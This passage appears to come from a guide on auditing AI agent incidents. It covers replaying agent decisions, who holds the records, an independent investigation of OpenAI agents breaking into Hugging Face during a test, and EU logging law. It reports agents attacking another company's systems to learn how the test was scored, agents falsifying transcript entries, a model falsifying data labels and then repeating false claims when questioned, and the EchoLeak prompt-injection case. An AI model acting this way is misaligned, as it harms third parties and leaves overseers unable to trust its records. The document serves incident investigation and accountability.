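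Outside evaluators depend on the provider for access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning text on two of those days. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning text, so it compared Astra's awareness of being evaluated with that of the older GPT-5.5.

An operator should therefore find out before deployment whether the provider's interface returns the full text, a summary or nothing. The operator also needs to know how long the provider stores the text, who can read it there and whether the operator can export it after a session. The harness should save whatever it receives with the prompt and the exact model version, and label summaries as such. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save the full text itself, but its customers then depend on the company's record.

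### Replaying the record or rerunning the model

An auditor can also go through B's decision again. Vispute and Kadam distinguish three ways of doing this:

| Mode | Tool results | Model's work | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrate | Recorded | Recorded | What the original record contains, step by step |
| Mock | Recorded | New | What a model concludes from the same results |
| Live | New | New execution of the original plan | What happens under present conditions |

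Only narration leaves the original run unchanged. In mock replay, a model receives the old tool results and reasons about them again. This is safe for K1, because the replay sends no commands to the key system. Vispute and Kadam intend it mainly for testing a new model or prompt on past investigations, and they plan a trial with 50 incidents. However, the model may try to open a file that B never opened, for which there is no recorded result.

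A rerun can differ even if the prompt is the same. Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different tool call and change everything after it. Small rounding differences between computers can also change which piece of text is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The provider may have updated or retired the model since the original run. Wu and colleagues note that the same task can produce different tool orders, repeated calls and diverging branches. In a live rerun, K1 also no longer works, and the refunds service may already have a new key.

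One rerun is therefore weak evidence, but many can show a tendency. Suppose an auditor replays B's last step 20 times with the original prompt, and the model revokes K1 in 16 of them. It never revokes K1 when the auditor removes the security approval from the prompt, and does so all 20 times when the auditor removes B's warning instead. These results would suggest that the approval mattered a lot and the warning only a little. That makes it more plausible that B treated the approval as overriding its warning, but doesn't prove it did so in the original session.

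The auditor could also ask the model why it revoked K1. A new session would receive the transcript and write an explanation, but the computation that produced the original command is gone. Unless somebody kept the reasoning text, the model is in much the same position as any other reader of the transcript. Its explanation may be right, but the auditor can't judge that from how fluent it sounds.

Asking sooner doesn't guarantee a true answer either. OpenAI describes one of Apollo Research's simulated research tasks, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked about it afterward, Astra answered some questions by repeating false claims or withholding corrections. If an auditor asks for a new explanation of the K1 decision, the file should state which model version wrote it, when, and what material the model received. The auditor should also store the explanation separately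 from the intent B recorded at the time, so that nobody mistakes it for the original reason.

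## What outside auditors can see and establish

An auditor who wants to read agent B's prompts or replay its last step has to get the records from other parties, who hold nearly all of them. The table shows which records each party to the K1 case would normally have, though contracts and settings can change this.

| Party | Normally has | Normally lacks | Can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor agent | The handoff note, the shared store and the current files | Its predecessor's context, and often the transcript and reasoning text | Whether the finding holds now, and whether the work was done if it can open the transcript |
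| Operator | Prompts, transcripts, tool logs and the shared store | Details of the model's training, and sometimes the full reasoning text | What the agents did, and whether the evidence supported the finding |
| Model provider | The text that went into and out of the model, for as long as it stores it, and the model version | Events in the operator's systems that no tool result mentions | What the model received and wrote |
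| Customer | The effects on its own account, and whatever the operator discloses | Prompts, transcripts and internal logs | That refunds failed, and whether a log matches a witness's fingerprint |
| Outside auditor | Public statements, until somebody grants access | Everything else, including a way to tell whether the material it receives is complete | Whatever the terms of access allow |

Public statements are rarely enough to determine the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email containing hidden instructions. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had not stopped the instructions, but not whether Copilot mistook them for a user's request or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator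 would need the activity logs, the reasoning text and the documentation of Copilot's defenses.

### Three investigators at OpenAI

Outsiders had much better access to the records of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so it held both sets of records. It gave access to two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their terms of access as well as their findings.

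The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, although the original plan was a single two-day visit. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request datasets. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

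OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the team on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they concealed their actions. The questions did not cover related behavior during training since May, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The report therefore can't establish whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI should have stopped it sooner.

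OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 passages to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used.

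The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This tells readers whether the investigators think a redaction matters, but readers have to trust their judgment. The investigators also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims.

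### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts on the first visit, and about 200 more when the team asked for a broader set. It had selected them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can confirm those steps, but they may leave out agents that did something nobody thought to search for.

The investigators could test the selection because they also had a copy of a message board on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agent for only three of these. OpenAI later found six, and its own larger check indicated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

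For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple text search for the message board's name. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, because many have gaps or end too early. A sample of 100 is small for the first claim, since a result of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share slightly below 95%. Still, the improvement over the earlier set is far too large to be due to chance.

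Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the team found were small and obvious, but it may have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and by then agents may have been able to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that this changed their copy significantly, but can't rule it out. They could have checked for changes if an outside witness had stored a fingerprint of the board on 13 July.

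An auditor could test the company's records about K1 in the same way, by drawing entries at random from the key system's own log and looking for each one in the transcripts. The test requires a second record that the company did not select for the auditor.

### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget. The team therefore looked for places where an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. It estimated the times in between from the number of transcript entries:

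estimated time = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times at entries n₁ and n₂, and n is the entry in question. If entry 200 shows 14:00 and entry 260 shows 14:12, the estimated time for entry 230 is 14:06. The formula spaces entries evenly in time, so one slow command can make the estimate wrong by several minutes.

The investigators tested the method in about 139,000 cases by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. This test favors the method because known times tend to cluster. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for actions between known times were accurate to within a few minutes. Estimates could still be off by hours where known times are sparse, or near the start or end of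 a transcript.

Such estimates can show which day a project began, but not always which of two agents acted first. If the K1 transcripts had the same gap, an auditor might estimate that B recorded its warning about the refunds service at 14:06, while the security team's email shows approval at 14:05. The auditor couldn't tell from these times whether the team could have seen the warning before it approved the revocation. A harness that saves the time of every tool call avoids the problem with almost no overhead.

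### Using a model to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although the same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. It explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running the same model summarized the results, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

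These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the team didn't have time to read much of the output from some searches. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's behavior had been malicious and deceptive.

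The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have detected it. Using one model on both sides increases the risk of shared blind spots. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's premises, might have reduced this risk without exposing the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They call their answers preliminary and are less confident in them than they would be for a simpler incident. Their evidence is strongest on what happened, which is that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. A search that found no examples of something is weaker evidence, because the model could easily have missed a few among so many pages.

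The investigators are also less certain about the agents' motives. An analysis agent classified the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined the attack at about the same time. It labeled about 60% as mainly seeking to learn how the test was scored, and about 30% as mainly seeking task solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not check these labels in detail and note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

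### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had to begin its investigation without OpenAI's records. When its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company did not yet know which model had run the attacking agents. It had used AI agents to analyze the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The METR and Redwood team had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI gave the team unfiltered access. An auditor who may have to investigate an attack should therefore arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

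A longer report from Hugging Face later in July was more cautious about the log. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover". Hugging Face had retrieved "some of the agent logs" from an outside server the agents had used and matched them with records from its own platform. It could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted material. Nobody can tell from the number of recovered actions how many were lost.

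The two investigations reached different conclusions about the purpose of the attack. Hugging Face could establish which commands had run on its servers and what data they had reached, but it had to guess at the motive, and it inferred that "the agent" was trying to steal the test's solutions. The METR and Redwood team had the raw reasoning text of hundreds of agents and concluded that the main purpose was to find out how the scoring worked. The team's conclusion has more evidence behind it, although a model's reasoning text doesn't always reflect its actual reasons.

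The published accounts are not fully independent. According to Fortune, OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's longer report. OpenAI drew on the METR and Redwood investigation for its own technical report and had advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings. The METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. When the accounts agree on a point, a reader should check whether they are based on separate evidence.

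### Legal duties to keep logs and allow audits

OpenAI admitted the investigators voluntarily. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires logs for high-risk systems whether or not the companies involved want an investigation. The high-risk category includes certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Three articles of the Act deal with logs:

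| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, in designing the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates. |
| 19 | The provider | It keeps the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. |
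| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organization that uses the system | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, on the same terms. It also monitors the system and reports serious incidents. |

Other EU or national laws, particularly those on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. "Provider" here means whoever puts the high-risk system on the market, which may not be the company that made the underlying model.

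These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The three articles do not require a record of the model's reasons. They don't mention reasoning text, hash chains or outside witnesses, and Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification. A separate article gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company could write that explanation after the decision, so it isn't evidence of what led the model to its output.

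The articles also don't give customers or private auditors a right to read the logs, although another part of the Act lets authorities request them from providers. The articles probably wouldn't cover K1 anyway, since revoking a signing key for a refunds service is unlikely to count as a high-risk use.

The EU's rules on serious incidents come closer to what an auditor needs. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025, which committed signatories to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", along with a root cause analysis. But it did not describe how to conduct that analysis or what information to base it on.

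An Illinois measure, SB 315, provides for independent audits from 2028. A duty to undergo an audit does not in itself include a duty to record why a model took an action. Auditors will still have trouble establishing what happened if the transcripts have been deleted or if they receive only a selection.

### What to keep, and for how long

Researchers who study incidents want companies to keep much more than these articles spell out. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep in case an investigator asks:

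| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including reasoning text, with times and anonymized user and session identifiers |
| The AI system | The exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings and links to public documentation | Training and evaluation documents, and a log of changes for each version |
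| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

A record of the tool's state would be especially useful for K1, because the key's status before and after the attempted revocation would show whether it took effect. The researchers also want logs from every part of the system because the fault may be outside the model, for instance if B's harness dropped the warning about refunds.

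How long the records last matters as much as what they contain. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a service that runs once a quarter still depended on K1, the company might discover the problem two months after the provider had deleted its copy. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default, which left those customers to keep any records they wanted.

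Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and could harm the people whose data they contain if it leaks or someone uses it for another purpose. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation is needed. They would also allow longer storage from the start where errors are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent gives financial advice or can make purchases with a user's account. For K1, a company could keep transcripts for a year if they led to a permanent revocation, and delete those of routine file searches much sooner.

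Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict who can read a record than to delete it. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programs, including access on the developer's premises. During the visits to OpenAI, for example, the investigators could read the raw reasoning text, while OpenAI controlled what they published. The public still can't check the paraphrased passages, but a second team with the same access could.

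An investigator who wants to rerun a decision also needs the same model version and software environment. OpenAI encrypted the research model when deactivating it, so a later team might be able to test it with OpenAI's permission. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't preserve a copy itself. For an agent that can revoke keys, the company could ask the provider to keep that version available for as long as the company keeps the transcripts.
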